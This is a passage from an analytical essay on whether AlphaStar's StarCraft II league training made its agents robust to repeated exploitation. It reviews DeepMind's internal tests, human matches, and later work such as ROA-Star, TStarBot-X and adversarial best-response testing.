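To measure the effect of exploiters, DeepMind trained three leagues, again in the small one-map setup. One had only main agents, the next added main exploiters, and the last added league exploiters as well. Vinyals and colleagues report the Elo of the main agents and the relative population performance (RPP) of each whole league:

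| League | Elo of main agents | RPP of the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Plus main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Plus league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter made the main agents stronger. The total gain of 284 Elo points means winning roughly 70% of games against the weaker agent, by the paper's rating formula. This is the most direct evidence that exploiters help, because the Elo column rates only the main agents.

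However, the test opponents were not independent of the method, because half of the 40 early players among them were league exploiters from the full AlphaStar league. A main agent trained with league exploiters had therefore practised against the type of opponent that made up a third of the test. The 17 strategy-following agents came from training without exploiters, so a separate rating against them would have been more informative.

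The RPP figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret, because exploiters count as members of their league. Adding players to a league can't lower its score if the existing players stay the same, since the best mixture can leave the new ones out. Some of the rise from 6% to 62% may therefore come from the exploiters winning games themselves, which doesn't help a main agent that has to play alone.

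The runs were also too short to learn much about resets from them. Each lasted 10¹⁰ steps, in which a main exploiter that always reaches its time limit resets only twice, and a league exploiter resets about once on average. If each agent had its own limit of 10¹⁰ steps, the leagues with exploiters also had more training in total, and a league of main agents with the same total would have been a fairer comparison.

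### Cycles among exploiters and main agents

In the full 44-day league, around 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles included an exploiter and only around 200 did not. The larger number of exploiters explains just a small part of that gap. With about 264 main players out of 900, there are about 3 million trios of main players and 118 million trios with at least one exploiter. About 2.5% of the trios with an exploiter form a cycle, which is several hundred times the rate among trios of main players (less than 0.01%).

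This fits the intended roles of exploiters as specialists, which beat some opponents and lose badly to others, and main agents as generalists. But the large published total doesn't separate two kinds of cycle. Some consist of three exploiters with different tricks. Others may consist of a new main agent that beats an old one, which beats an exploiter, which in turn beats the new main agent. In the second kind, the new main agent has a weakness the old one didn't have, which would be a sign of forgetting or of a fix that created a new weakness.

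The small number of cycles among main players is also weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The main players are successive versions of three agents, and training rewarded each version for beating the earlier ones, so the method should produce consistent wins over them. A weakness that all main players share would not create any cycles among them, because none of them would use it against the others.

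## What AlphaStar's own tests show about repeated exploitation

Besides counting cycles, Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind used about 130 million games between agents to check whether the main agents had become harder to exploit. They rated every player against the whole league, tested the main agents against 17 agents that had never been in it, and calculated which mixture of players was hardest to exploit. They also entered the main agents in anonymous online games against people. The games between agents are strong evidence that the league didn't keep cycling through the same strategies. Neither kind of test shows much about how a finished agent would fare against an opponent who studies it and keeps attacking it.

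### Main exploiters got worse

Each saved player was rated against the entire league, so early and late players faced the same opponents. The main agents' ratings rose steadily for all three races, while the main exploiters' ratings fell. The fall therefore means that later main exploiters were worse at beating the league as a whole, not that they faced tougher competition.

The resets make this result more informative because every main exploiter started afresh with the same limited budget. The league therefore repeated almost the same experiment about 40 times or more for each race, each time against newer main agents. If exploiters with a fixed budget do worse and worse, exploits are probably taking longer to find. Vinyals and colleagues similarly conclude that the main agents grew more robust. But a longer search might still have found exploits.

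The ratings are also an indirect measure of how well exploiters did at their task of beating the current main agents. An exploiter that always beat the three newest main players and lost to everyone else would have found a serious weakness, but it would get a very low rating because it beat only 3 of almost 900 opponents. The falling ratings could therefore mean that later exploiters found fewer weaknesses, or that they found weaknesses with strategies that worked against fewer opponents. The exploiters' win rates against the main agents they trained against would separate these explanations, but the ratings combine them with results against all other opponents. The first explanation is more likely, since few exploiters seem to have reached a 70% win rate in time.

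A failed exploiter may also have run out of time after its reset. The main agents keep learning while it trains, so a trick that works at first may stop working before the exploiter has perfected it. Someone attacking the finished agent doesn't have this problem, because that agent no longer learns.

### Seventeen strategies from outside the league

DeepMind called the 17 test agents validation agents. They are the same strategy-following agents it used in its smaller experiments, and one of them plays a cannon rush. They never joined the full league, so the league's main agents couldn't practise against them.

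At intervals during the 44 days, DeepMind played the main agents against each validation agent 160 times. The caption of the published graph almost certainly swaps the two sides. It describes a steady rise in the share of validation agents that beat the main agents in more than 80 of the 160 games, which would mean the main agents got worse. But the axis is labelled "Validation strategies beaten", the main text reports that the main agents improved, and the caption itself presents the rise as a sign of robustness.

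On that reading, main agents beat a growing share of strategies that they had not trained against. This is better evidence of robustness than results within the league, where the main agents had trained through PFSP against the same players they later faced. It counts against the worry that they only learned to beat a fixed list of opponents.

The measure is crude, though, because a strategy counts as beaten once the main agent wins 81 games out of 160. An agent that won 52% of its games against each of the 17 strategies would probably score close to 100%, while one that won 95% against 16 of them and lost every game to the last would score 94%. The second agent is better against 16 of the strategies, but any opponent who knew the last one could beat it every time. The graph shows only the total, so a reader can't tell whether the main agents ever learned to beat the cannon rush.

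The validation agents were also new opponents using strategies that people already played, and the main agents had spent part of their training following build orders from human games. Each validation agent had learned its strategy elsewhere and played it the same way whether or not it worked, without looking for weaknesses in the main agents. An attacker would watch the agent lose to one opening and then improve that opening.

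### What a Nash mixture over the league can't reveal

In the last internal test, DeepMind used the table of results between players to calculate the mixture of players that no player in the league could beat on average, and repeated the calculation as the league grew. If training had cycled through the same strategies, old players would have stayed in the mixture, as rock does in rock-paper-scissors no matter how many times an agent returns to it.

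Recent players received most of the weight in the mixture. Main player 40, for example, entered the mixture when the league saved it on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents had completely overtaken it. Vinyals and colleagues conclude that there was little forgetting or cycling. This is fair for the strategies the league had found, since an old player that still beat the newest ones would normally have stayed in the mixture.

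A strategy that no player uses can't appear in the calculation. The table below gives invented average scores for the player in each row against the player in each column, where +0.8 means winning 90% of games and losing 10%. The first three players were saved from the same league on days 10, 20 and 30. The outsider uses an attack that no player in the league has ever learned.

| | Day 10 | Day 20 | Day 30 | Outsider |
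|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Day 20 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Day 30 | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Outsider | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 | 0 |

The league's developers see only the first three rows and columns. The day 30 player beats the other two, so the Nash mixture puts all its weight on that player. Its exploitability within the league is zero, and training seems to have made steady progress.

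Adding the outsider changes the mixture to 40% day 10, 20% day 30 and 40% outsider. Against this mixture, the day 30 player gains 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from games with the day 10 player and loses 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the outsider, for an average of zero. The day 10 player and the outsider also average zero, and the day 20 player averages −0.04, so no player beats the mixture on average. The weight of the day 30 player, the newest, has fallen from 100% to 20%, and its exploitability is at least 0.8 because it loses to the outsider by that much.

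The day 10 player also beats the outsider 70% of the time, while the day 30 player loses to it 90% of the time. Training has therefore destroyed a useful defence. The developers can't see this because no player in their league uses the attack that the defence stops. A Nash mixture over a league can thus rule out some kinds of forgetting but not all.

DeepMind's calculation has two further limits. The published graph's axis numbers only main agents, so it doesn't show how much weight, if any, exploiters received. A large weight on recent exploiters would suggest that the main agents still had weaknesses. The mixture can also contain several players that make up for one another's weaknesses, whereas DeepMind used a single final agent for each race in games against people.

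All three internal results come from one 44-day league. The paper counts the three races as independent experiments, but the main agents for each race trained against one another, so a fault in the league could have affected all three races.

### Anonymous games on Battle.net

In the summer of 2019, DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, which matches players of similar strength. It entered three versions for each race: the supervised agent, a midpoint agent from day 27 of training and the final agent from day 44. The supervised agents played 30 games each and the midpoint agents played 60 each. The final agents played 30 each, starting from the midpoint agents' ratings. Opponents had agreed that they might face AlphaStar but didn't know when they were playing it.

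Battle.net's rating system resembles Elo. Vinyals and colleagues report these results for the final agents:

| Final agent | Rating | All games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

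These ratings put AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. It won 61 of 90 games against people from outside the league, including many of the server's best players. A program that had only learned to beat its own training partners would be very unlikely to do that.

DeepMind had difficulty keeping the games anonymous. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* reports that after the announcement in July, players tried to work out whether they had met the agent and posted replays of suspicious matches. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* (2019), players identified the accounts because three of them had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and the replays contained actions that a person would find extremely hard to perform. By then the midpoint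 agents had played 50 games. DeepMind stopped testing them at 60, although their ratings were still rising, and spread the final agents' games over several accounts.

These precautions were sensible for measuring ordinary playing strength, because if opponents had recognised the agent and tried special tricks, its rating would no longer have been comparable with a human player's. But the precautions also prevented opponents from learning how to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

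A rare weakness has little effect on an agent's rating. Suppose an agent wins 60% of ordinary games but always loses to one trick, which 5% of opponents use, so it wins 57% of its games overall. Under the paper's rating formula, the trick lowers its rating by about 45 points, which is less than the uncertainty of up to 50 points that DeepMind considered acceptable. In 30 games, the agent would meet the trick only once or twice, but it would lose every game if every opponent knew the trick and used it.

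Repeated play also favours people because they learn between games and the agent doesn't. DeepMind tested frozen copies, so a weakness in the final Zerg agent's first game was still there in its thirtieth. A person who had lost to a cannon rush would watch for another in the next game. A frozen agent can vary its play, but only in ways it learned during training.

### The cannon rush losses

DeepMind released replays of all the online games, and some show this kind of weakness. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) report in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. They attribute the losses to poor scouting, meaning that AlphaStar rarely checked effectively what its opponent was doing, which made it fragile against such attacks in Protoss-versus-Protoss games.

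These losses are striking because people had used the cannon rush for years and DeepMind had included it among the 17 validation strategies. The main agents may never have learned to beat the validation agent that used the rush. They may also have beaten it narrowly, or beaten a clumsy version of the rush and then lost to people who performed it better. In any of these cases, the total share of strategies beaten could still have risen as reported.

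The losses also suggest a gap in the exploiters' search. If an exploiter had used a strong cannon rush, the main agent would have had a lot of practice against it. Either no exploiter played the rush well enough, or the main agent learned a defence that failed against human versions. Which of these happened can't be determined from the replays. The league need not have regressed in either case, because newer main agents could have beaten older ones throughout while all of them scouted badly.

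It is less clear how often AlphaStar lost to cannon rushes. Huang and colleagues don't count the losses or identify which of the three versions suffered them. The final Protoss agent lost only three of its 14 games against Protoss, so cannon rushes beat it at most three times in that matchup. Huang and colleagues had also built a competing agent, which gave them a reason to emphasise AlphaStar's faults. Still, the replays are public, and later opponents could copy even a single easy win.

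Experienced observers had similar doubts in 2019. Dave Churchill, a computer scientist who peer-reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that AlphaStar remained vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player who advised DeepMind, praised the new version in DeepMind's announcement but said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Neither tested how reliably a player could exploit these weaknesses.

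### The professional matches of December 2018

Accounts of AlphaStar often combine the Battle.net results with ten earlier wins over professionals, but an older version won those games. AI Impacts dates the match against Dario "TLO" Wünsch to 12 December 2018 and the match against Komincz to 19 December. AlphaStar won both 5–0. Wünsch normally played Zerg but had to play Protoss, while Komincz specialised in Protoss. The two versions differed in several ways:

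| | December 2018 | Battle.net, final agents |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three |
| Maps | One | Four |
| View of the game | All visible units at once | Through a camera that the agent had to move |
| Limits on speed | Looser | Stricter |
| Agents that people faced | Several from the league | One for each race |
| Games won | 10 of 10 | 61 of 90 |

The ten wins are weak evidence about repeated exploitation, because neither professional met the same agent twice in his five consecutive games. DeepMind drew the agents from the league's Nash mixture without replacement, so if Komincz noticed a weakness in one game, the next agent might not have it. Changing agents is a reasonable way to play a mixed strategy, and it might make a real product harder to exploit. But the matches didn't test whether one agent can withstand an opponent who has worked out how it plays.

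AlphaStar's speed and precision also make its wins harder to interpret. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, lists several decisions that professionals would consider questionable, such as attacking well-defended high ground, and compares some of AlphaStar's unit control to that of inhumanly fast programs. Such control can let an agent survive strategic mistakes that would lose the game for a slower player, so the December results may have hidden weaknesses that an opponent could exploit once the agent had stricter limits.

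Komincz won a live rematch in January 2019 against an AlphaStar prototype that had to use a camera. Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019) reports that DeepMind had trained the prototype for seven days and hadn't tested it against a professional before, and that Komincz exploited some of its shortcomings. The camera version had a rating above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, well above DeepMind's estimates for both professionals.

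The loss is a reason to be careful with ratings that come from games between agents. The agents used to produce those ratings had no chance to adapt to the prototype, whereas Komincz had already played five games against related agents. But one game can't show that the prototype's rating was wrong, since a much stronger player sometimes loses. The prototype was also new, and the camera made its task harder than that of the earlier agents.

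### Public games at BlizzCon

In *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*, Mamiit describes how Blizzard set up computers at its fan convention in November 2019 so that people could finally play AlphaStar knowing it was their opponent. Two days of open games would have been a good opportunity to see whether visitors found a winning trick and passed it on, but Mamiit gives no results and doesn't mention whether anyone played more than once.

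The best-documented series at the event is also weak evidence. In a forum thread with posts by franzji (2019) and others, one user links to tweets from Wünsch, by then a co-author of the AlphaStar paper, and reports that AlphaStar beat the Zerg professional Serral 4–1. Another user replies that Serral couldn't use his own equipment or his usual keyboard shortcuts. If both are right, AlphaStar beat a top professional several times even though he knew he was playing it, but he was playing under a handicap.

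Another player in the thread claims that AlphaStar repeatedly falls into the same trap within a single game, and points to a long Terran game against Zerg in the released replays. That would be a serious fault, because an opponent could exploit it without needing a second game. But the player is anonymous and also boasts that he could crush AlphaStar, so his claim deserves little weight until someone checks how often the mistake occurs. The Serral series can't settle the question, because five games give a player little time to find a weakness, confirm that it works and use it again.

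## Why exploiters stop finding weaknesses, and attempts to improve them

AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful as training went on. The main agents may have had few weaknesses left, or the exploiters may have failed to find the ones that remained. Either would lower the exploiters' win rate, so the win rate alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

A better exploiter can help to show whether the main agent is robust or the first exploiter missed a weakness, provided both attack the same agent. Suppose an exploiter of AlphaStar's type wins 30% of its games against a frozen main agent. If an exploiter with a better search method then wins 90% against that agent, the first exploiter missed a weakness. If the better exploiter also wins only 30%, the agent looks more robust, although an even better exploiter might still beat it.

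Both explanations can be partly true. Exploiters tend to find the easiest attacks first, so the main agent learns to counter those first, and later exploiters must find harder ones with the same training budget.

The same ambiguity arises in Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained adversaries against frozen copies of Solly, an agent that plays the game, from different stages of its training. The adversaries gained about 1.0 units per round against an early copy but only about 0.25 against more advanced ones. The paper treats these scores as lower bounds on Solly's exploitability. Solly had probably improved, but the falling scores can't show how much weakness remained.

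### Giving exploiters a plan to follow

The most detailed attempt to improve exploiters in StarCraft II is ROA-Star, which Tencent published in 2023. Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters seemed to become ineffective later in training. They suspected this was because an exploiter that freely explores all possible strategies has little chance of finding one that beats a strong agent. ROA-Star therefore gives most exploiters a strategy statistic z to follow, whereas AlphaStar gave z only to its main agents.

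The team grouped human games by build order and selected 193 different z from the groups. While the main agent trains with these, the league keeps running averages of its win rate and its execution deviation when it tries to follow each z. Execution deviation is the edit distance between the agent's actual build order and the one in z, meaning the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. If z lists a Gateway, a Stargate and a Void Ray, and the agent builds a Gateway, a Forge and a Void Ray, the distance is 1.

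An exploitative exploiter starts as a copy of the current main agent and follows a z from the 10% with the highest win rates. It keeps that z until its next reset, while the main agent gets a new one for each game. The exploiter can therefore spend all its training on the timing and unit control of one plan that already works well. It can also move further from human play, because its training penalises differences from the main agent it copied rather than from the supervised agent.

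An explorative exploiter starts from the supervised agent and follows a z from the 15% with the highest execution deviation. The main agent plays these plans badly, so self-play gives it little practice defending against them. The explorative exploiter is meant to find whole strategies that the main agent can't handle, whereas the exploitative exploiter looks for flaws in how the main agent fights.

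Getting an exploiter to follow an unfamiliar plan took further changes. Under AlphaStar's edit-distance reward, agents collected points for building the common units in z and skipped the critical ones. ROA-Star's explorative exploiters are rewarded for each correct item only until their first mistake. In the example above, an agent that skipped the Stargate would get credit for the Gateway and nothing after it. Training also adds a loss term, −log π(a), where a is the action that builds the missing item. The term is large when the agent rarely chooses a, so reducing it makes the agent choose a more often.

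Huang and colleagues tested this on six build orders that the main agent rarely followed correctly. With AlphaStar's reward, the exploiters' success rate on the last item was zero for all six build orders. With the new method, it was between 50% and 80%. This is strong evidence of a search problem, because the exploiters couldn't learn these plans even when the reward specified them. An AlphaStar exploiter, which gets no plan, would be even less likely to find them. But the test measured only whether exploiters could carry out the plans, some of which may not beat a good main agent.

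In the full ROA-Star league, half of all resets produce an explorative exploiter, 30% produce an exploitative one and 20% produce an ordinary AlphaStar exploiter.

### Teaching agents to scout

In ROA-Star, Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the poor scouting that they blamed for AlphaStar's losses to cannon rushes. They trained a separate model on human games. It uses the enemy units and buildings that the agent can see to predict how many of each type exist, which technologies the opponent is researching, and whether important buildings stand outside the opponent's base. All agents in the league receive the model's summary of the opponent's strategy as an extra input.

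Agents also earn a reward for scouting. The model's error at time t is

H(t) = −Σ yᵢ log Pᵢ, summed over all possible answers i,

where yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to that answer. Every 30 seconds, the agent gets a reward equal to the largest drop in H since the start of that period. Suppose the opponent has a hidden Dark Shrine and the model thinks this is only 10% likely. That adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the error. If a scout sees something that raises the probability to 80%, the contribution falls to about 0.2 and the agent earns 2.1. There is no penalty if H rises, since predictions naturally get harder as a game goes on.

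Huang and colleagues compared main agents with and without these additions after five days of training, against opponents that each followed one of four fixed plans. With the additions, the win rate rose from 22% to 52% against an attack with Stalkers that could teleport short distances, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against the other three plans. The agent with opponent modelling also adapted its buildings to the opponent more readily, for example by building more photon cannons against invisible Dark Templar.

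These gains matter for judging exploiters, because an agent that can't tell two attacks apart must defend against both in the same way. More practice against saved exploiters may then only move the weakness from one attack to the other.

### ROA-Star against the rebuilt AlphaStar

Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and the rebuilt AlphaStar for ten days each with equal computing power. Every pair of players from the two leagues then played 100 games. The first two rows below show how each final main agent did against all players from both leagues. In the last row, 0.5 would mean the two leagues were even.

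| | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's lowest win rate against any player | 1% | 44% |
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Relative population performance | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The 1% means that at least one player almost always beat the rebuilt AlphaStar's main agent, even though the agent won 70% of its games on average. The paper doesn't identify that player. If it came from the ROA-Star league, AlphaStar's exploiters had failed to prepare the main agent for it, which would support the poor-search explanation. If it was one of AlphaStar's own exploiters, the search had worked but the main agent had not yet learned a defence.

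ROA-Star's exploiters were also more varied than the rebuilt AlphaStar's. They scored 0.229, compared with 0.002, on a diversity measure that approaches zero when many players use nearly the same mix of units. They tried more kinds of attack with the same training time, including attacks from buildings hidden near the enemy base.

Another experiment compared parts of ROA-Star after five days. Each figure is a main agent's lowest win rate against any of the other main agents, so none of the opponents were exploiters. The published chart's bars are matched to its labels here in the only order that fits the paper's text.

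| Training method | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 6% |
| With exploiters that follow a random z | 12% |
| With opponent modelling and the scouting reward | 19% |
| With exploitative and explorative exploiters | 21% |
| Full ROA-Star | 50% |

Exploiters that followed random plans helped a little, and choosing and teaching the plans more carefully added another 9 points. But opponent modelling without any new exploiters helped almost as much as the new exploiters. Part of AlphaStar's trouble was therefore probably in how its agents recognised attacks, rather than in how its exploiters searched for them. The complete system gained 44 points over the rebuilt AlphaStar, while the separate gains from opponent modelling and the new exploiters add up to only 28. This is plausibly because exploiters provide the variety of attacks and scouting lets the main agent respond differently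 to each. With apparently one run per method, though, small differences such as 19% against 21% mean little.

The comparison is limited because its AlphaStar is a reconstruction by the team proposing the replacement, trained on one map with only Protoss against Protoss. At this team's speed, ten days of training came to roughly 9 × 10⁹ steps per agent, which the original AlphaStar completed in about two days. The late decline in the rebuilt league therefore corresponds to an early stage of DeepMind's run. The rebuilt league's exploiters may have struggled mainly because they had too little computing power to catch up after resets, in which case the result is weak evidence about AlphaStar's exploiters after a month.

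The opponents also came only from the two leagues, so the 44% doesn't measure the agent's worst result against all possible opponents. The new exploiters trained against ROA-Star's main agent rather than the rebuilt AlphaStar's. A more direct test would freeze the rebuilt AlphaStar's main agent, train both kinds of exploiter against it with the same budget, and compare their win rates.

Huang and colleagues also report that ROA-Star's main agent always had evenly matched opponents in its league. Such opponents are useful for training, but their presence doesn't show that exploiters kept finding weaknesses. An exploitative exploiter starts as a copy of the main agent, so it should win about half its games before it has learned anything.

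The number of saved players suggests that decisive exploits were rare even in ROA-Star. The main agent completed 4.42 × 10¹⁰ steps over the full 50-day run. A main exploiter training at the same speed would produce 110 players if it always reached its limit of 4 × 10⁸ steps. The actual number was 113, so main exploiters can seldom have beaten the main agent in 70% of games well before reaching that limit. The league's better exploiters may have faced a better main agent, so both explanations again remain possible.

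### Sixty games against professionals

The strongest evidence about repeated exploitation in this work comes from human players. Huang and colleagues invited three professional Protoss players, Cyan, Jieshi and MacSed, to play 20 games each against the main agent from day 50. The players knew their opponent and were encouraged to look for its weaknesses. They played ten games in one session and ten more a week later, with time between games to watch replays and plan. Cyan chose a fixed fee per game, while the other two chose to earn three times as much for a win as for a loss.

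| Player | World rank among Protoss players | Games won by ROA-Star | Games won by the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jieshi | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10 | 10 |

This was a much harder test than AlphaStar's anonymous online games. The agent won 32 of 60 games, and Huang and colleagues also show it scouting and stopping a professional's cannon rush. An agent with an obvious weakness would have done much worse.

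However, ROA-Star's win rate fell as the players learned more about it and tried more strategies. Huang and colleagues argue that because the win rate never finished below 50%, the players had not found a strategy that could beat ROA-Star continuously. The totals don't support such a strong conclusion, because they include the early games, when the players were still learning, and these could offset a player's better results later on.

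Huang and colleagues count the agent as the winner of a best-of-five against each player, so it won at least three of its first five games against each. It can therefore have won at most seven of the remaining 15 against Jieshi and MacSed. A player who lost eight of the first ten games, then found a strategy that won eight of the next ten, would also finish level at 10–10. The totals are equally consistent with a player finding a reliable strategy partway through and with a player never finding one.

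The series was also too short to estimate a win rate for the late games precisely. Players who experiment lose some games to ideas that don't work, which makes the agent look stronger than it would against someone repeating their best idea. In a better test, each player would choose a strategy after the 20 games and then play it in 20 more. If the agent still won about half, the claim would have much better support.

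A shorter contest followed the same pattern. The professional herO, then ranked second among Protoss players, lost his first best-of-three against ROA-Star 2–0 and won the second 2–1. Five games are too few to establish a trend, but *VGC-Bench* (2025) reports a similar result in competitive Pokémon. Its agent won games against an expert who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row.

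### Starting exploiters from a stronger position

Two earlier projects had tried to help exploiters that fell behind. *TStarBot-X* copied AlphaStar's settings on a smaller scale in 2020. In several runs, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early Zerg attacks, and the whole league used few types of unit. The exploiters' training periods had been shortened, so their poor results reflect the limited training budget more than the main agent's robustness.

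Besides varying the exploiters' starting points, the team introduced the adaptive evolutionary exploiter, which can continue from an earlier exploiter at the start of a new training period. The earlier exploiter must win between 20% and 50% of its games against the current main agent, and no later exploiter can have already continued from it. If several qualify, the new exploiter continues from the one whose win rate is closest to 50%. If none qualifies, it resets to its supervised starting point.

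This keeps skills that a reset would erase and drops attacks that the main agent has learned to beat most of the time. The upper limit also matters because, when the team tried always continuing from the strongest exploiter, several strong exploiters with nearly the same strategy could enter the league in quick succession and disrupt the main agent's training.

The full run lasted 57 days and produced 583 agents, of which 124 were main agents, 452 were exploiters and seven were supervised starting points. The exploiters kept up with the main agent throughout. On the last day, the main agent beat every earlier agent more than half the time, except a few of the newest exploiters. Exploiters each had only a quarter of the main agent's training chips, so they probably targeted its specific weaknesses rather than playing better in general.

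This supports the poor-search explanation for small leagues, because exploiters that would have fallen behind after a full reset could still threaten the main agent when they kept some of their training. But the team changed other parts of the method. The main agent had hand-written rules for responding to certain enemy units, and in the last 15 days a new training term improved all the agents. The main agent won 35 of 36 games against four human players, but the longest series against a Grandmaster was seven games over two dates.

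*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020), which describes a Terran agent called StarCraft Commander, reports the same difficulty. As the league grew larger and stronger, exploiters that started from the supervised agent took longer to train. The paper's solution, agent branching, starts an exploiter from the current main agent and rewards it for following a chosen z. The main agent's win rate against itself ranged from 35% to 65% depending on which z one side followed. An exploiter given the best z could therefore start near 65% and would need only a small improvement to become a serious threat. ROA-Star's exploitative exploiters later used much the same idea.

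Branching also helped with the reaper rush, a human attack that uses fast Terran units early in the game. Exploiters rewarded only for winning found it very hard to discover the rush and play it well. Once they had a z to guide them, they became much stronger at it, and the main agent learned a defence that also worked against people. The earlier exploiters had failed because of their search rather than the main agent's strength. Wang and colleagues give no win rates for the rush before and after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

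The team's tests against people were less suited to measuring repeated exploitation. StarCraft Commander won 17 of 20 games against players from Diamond to Grandmaster level, and all four games against two professionals. The team had trained three main agents and chose one at random for each of the 20 games, so a player who found a weakness might not face the same agent in the next game. The same was true of AlphaStar's matches against professionals.

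### Using the main agent's own judgement

An exploiter that receives a reward only when a game ends gets little information about which decisions mattered. The Minimax Exploiter uses the main agent's own estimates to provide more. For an action a in position s that leads to a new position s′, Bairamian and colleagues set the exploiter's reward to

r(s, a) − αγ max Q(s′, b), taken over the main agent's possible actions b,

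where r is the ordinary reward and Q is the main agent's estimate of how well it will do. The discount γ gives slightly less weight to later rewards, and α controls how much the main agent's estimate counts. The second term drops out when the game ends. If the main agent expects to do badly after the exploiter's move, the exploiter gets a better reward immediately instead of waiting for the result.

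This method can miss some of the best exploits, because they lead to positions that the main agent wrongly rates as good, and following its estimates too closely would steer an exploiter away from them. In a Connect 4 test, an agent that learned only to reverse its opponent's imperfect estimates lost most of its games, while one that combined a small share of those estimates with the real results learned faster than an ordinary agent. In the commercial fighting game *For Honor*, Bairamian and colleagues set α to only 0.01.

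An exploiter counted as successful when it won 85% of its duels against a frozen main agent. In about 100 hours, the Minimax Exploiter succeeded 16 times, or roughly once every 6 hours, and the ordinary exploiter succeeded 13 times, or roughly once every 8 hours. Main agents trained with the Minimax Exploiter also won between 66% and 80% of their duels against main agents trained with three other types of exploiter, though this comparison used only the best run of each type. The time saved in this duelling game was small and may not carry over to StarCraft II, where strategies take much longer to unfold.

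The 16 successes are an example of repeated exploitation. The main agent had to beat every opponent in its pool 85% of the time before the next exploiter could attack the new version. Each exploiter began from random settings and still found a way to win. The main agent improved, but beating all its known opponents never protected it permanently during those 100 hours.

### StarCraft II research since 2025

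In the five years after AlphaStar, researchers worked mainly to reduce the computation the league needed and to make its exploiters more varied. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists TStarBot-X, StarCraft Commander and ROA-Star as the projects that improved AlphaStar's training. Recent reviews, including *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning to Play* (2026), still use AlphaStar as their main StarCraft II example.

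Much of the newer work on the game uses language models. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) provides a benchmark in which language-model agents can play one another, and *Compiled Agency* (2026) studies coding agents that develop game-playing AI. AlphaStar's computing requirements, which *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) calls prohibitive, are one likely reason for the change.

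No StarCraft II league study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested exploitability, so the best evidence on the two explanations in this game still dates from 2020 to 2023. Tests in simpler games give some reason to doubt that a league removes most weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that newly trained adversaries in a fighting game beat frozen league-trained agents about 94% of the time.

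## Testing a finished agent with a newly trained adversary

The 94% figure for the fighting game comes from a test that works on any finished agent. Researchers freeze the agent and train a new opponent against it alone. This adversary can treat the frozen agent as part of the game's environment, just as league agents do with an opponent drawn from the league. Timbers and colleagues point out that the optimal solution to this learning problem is a best response to the agent.

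The test has four steps.

1. Save the agent and stop all learning. If it chooses moves at random with certain probabilities, it keeps those probabilities.
2. Pick a starting point for the adversary and train it in games against the saved agent, with a reward for winning.
3. Stop when the adversary's win rate levels off or the budget runs out, and freeze the adversary too.
4. Play a new set of games between the two, and report the adversary's win rate and how much training it needed.

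Training produces many versions of the adversary, and the one with the best record was probably a little lucky, so its win rate against the finished agent needs to be measured in new games.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Exploitability, E(x), is a maximum over all strategies, and the trained adversary is only one of them. For a frozen agent x in a symmetric zero-sum game, therefore,

u(trained adversary, x) ≤ E(x).

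If there are no draws, a win rate of w gives an average score of 2w − 1, which is a lower bound on exploitability. An adversary that wins 94% of its games therefore shows that exploitability is at least 0.88 out of a possible 1, subject to sampling error. An adversary that wins 30% gives a bound of −0.4, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative.

An adversary's failure to beat the agent is stronger evidence that the agent is robust when the adversary's training method is better. Timbers and colleagues designed a general method, ISMCTS-BR, which combines reinforcement learning with search. Before moving, the adversary looks ahead through possible continuations and uses a learned estimate of how good the resulting positions are. In games with hidden information, it also uses the frozen agent's move probabilities to infer what it can't see. Suppose a poker agent bets with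 all its strong hands and 20% of its weak ones, and the two are equally common. After a bet, the chance that it has a strong hand is 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83%. An adversary that knows the agent's probabilities can calculate this immediately instead of learning it from many games.

Timbers and colleagues tested the method in several games in 2020, including against agents based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for chess, shogi and Go. It came close to the exact answer in games small enough to compute one. StarCraft II is too large for this, so nobody can tell how far an adversary falls short of the exact answer.

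### Choices that change the result

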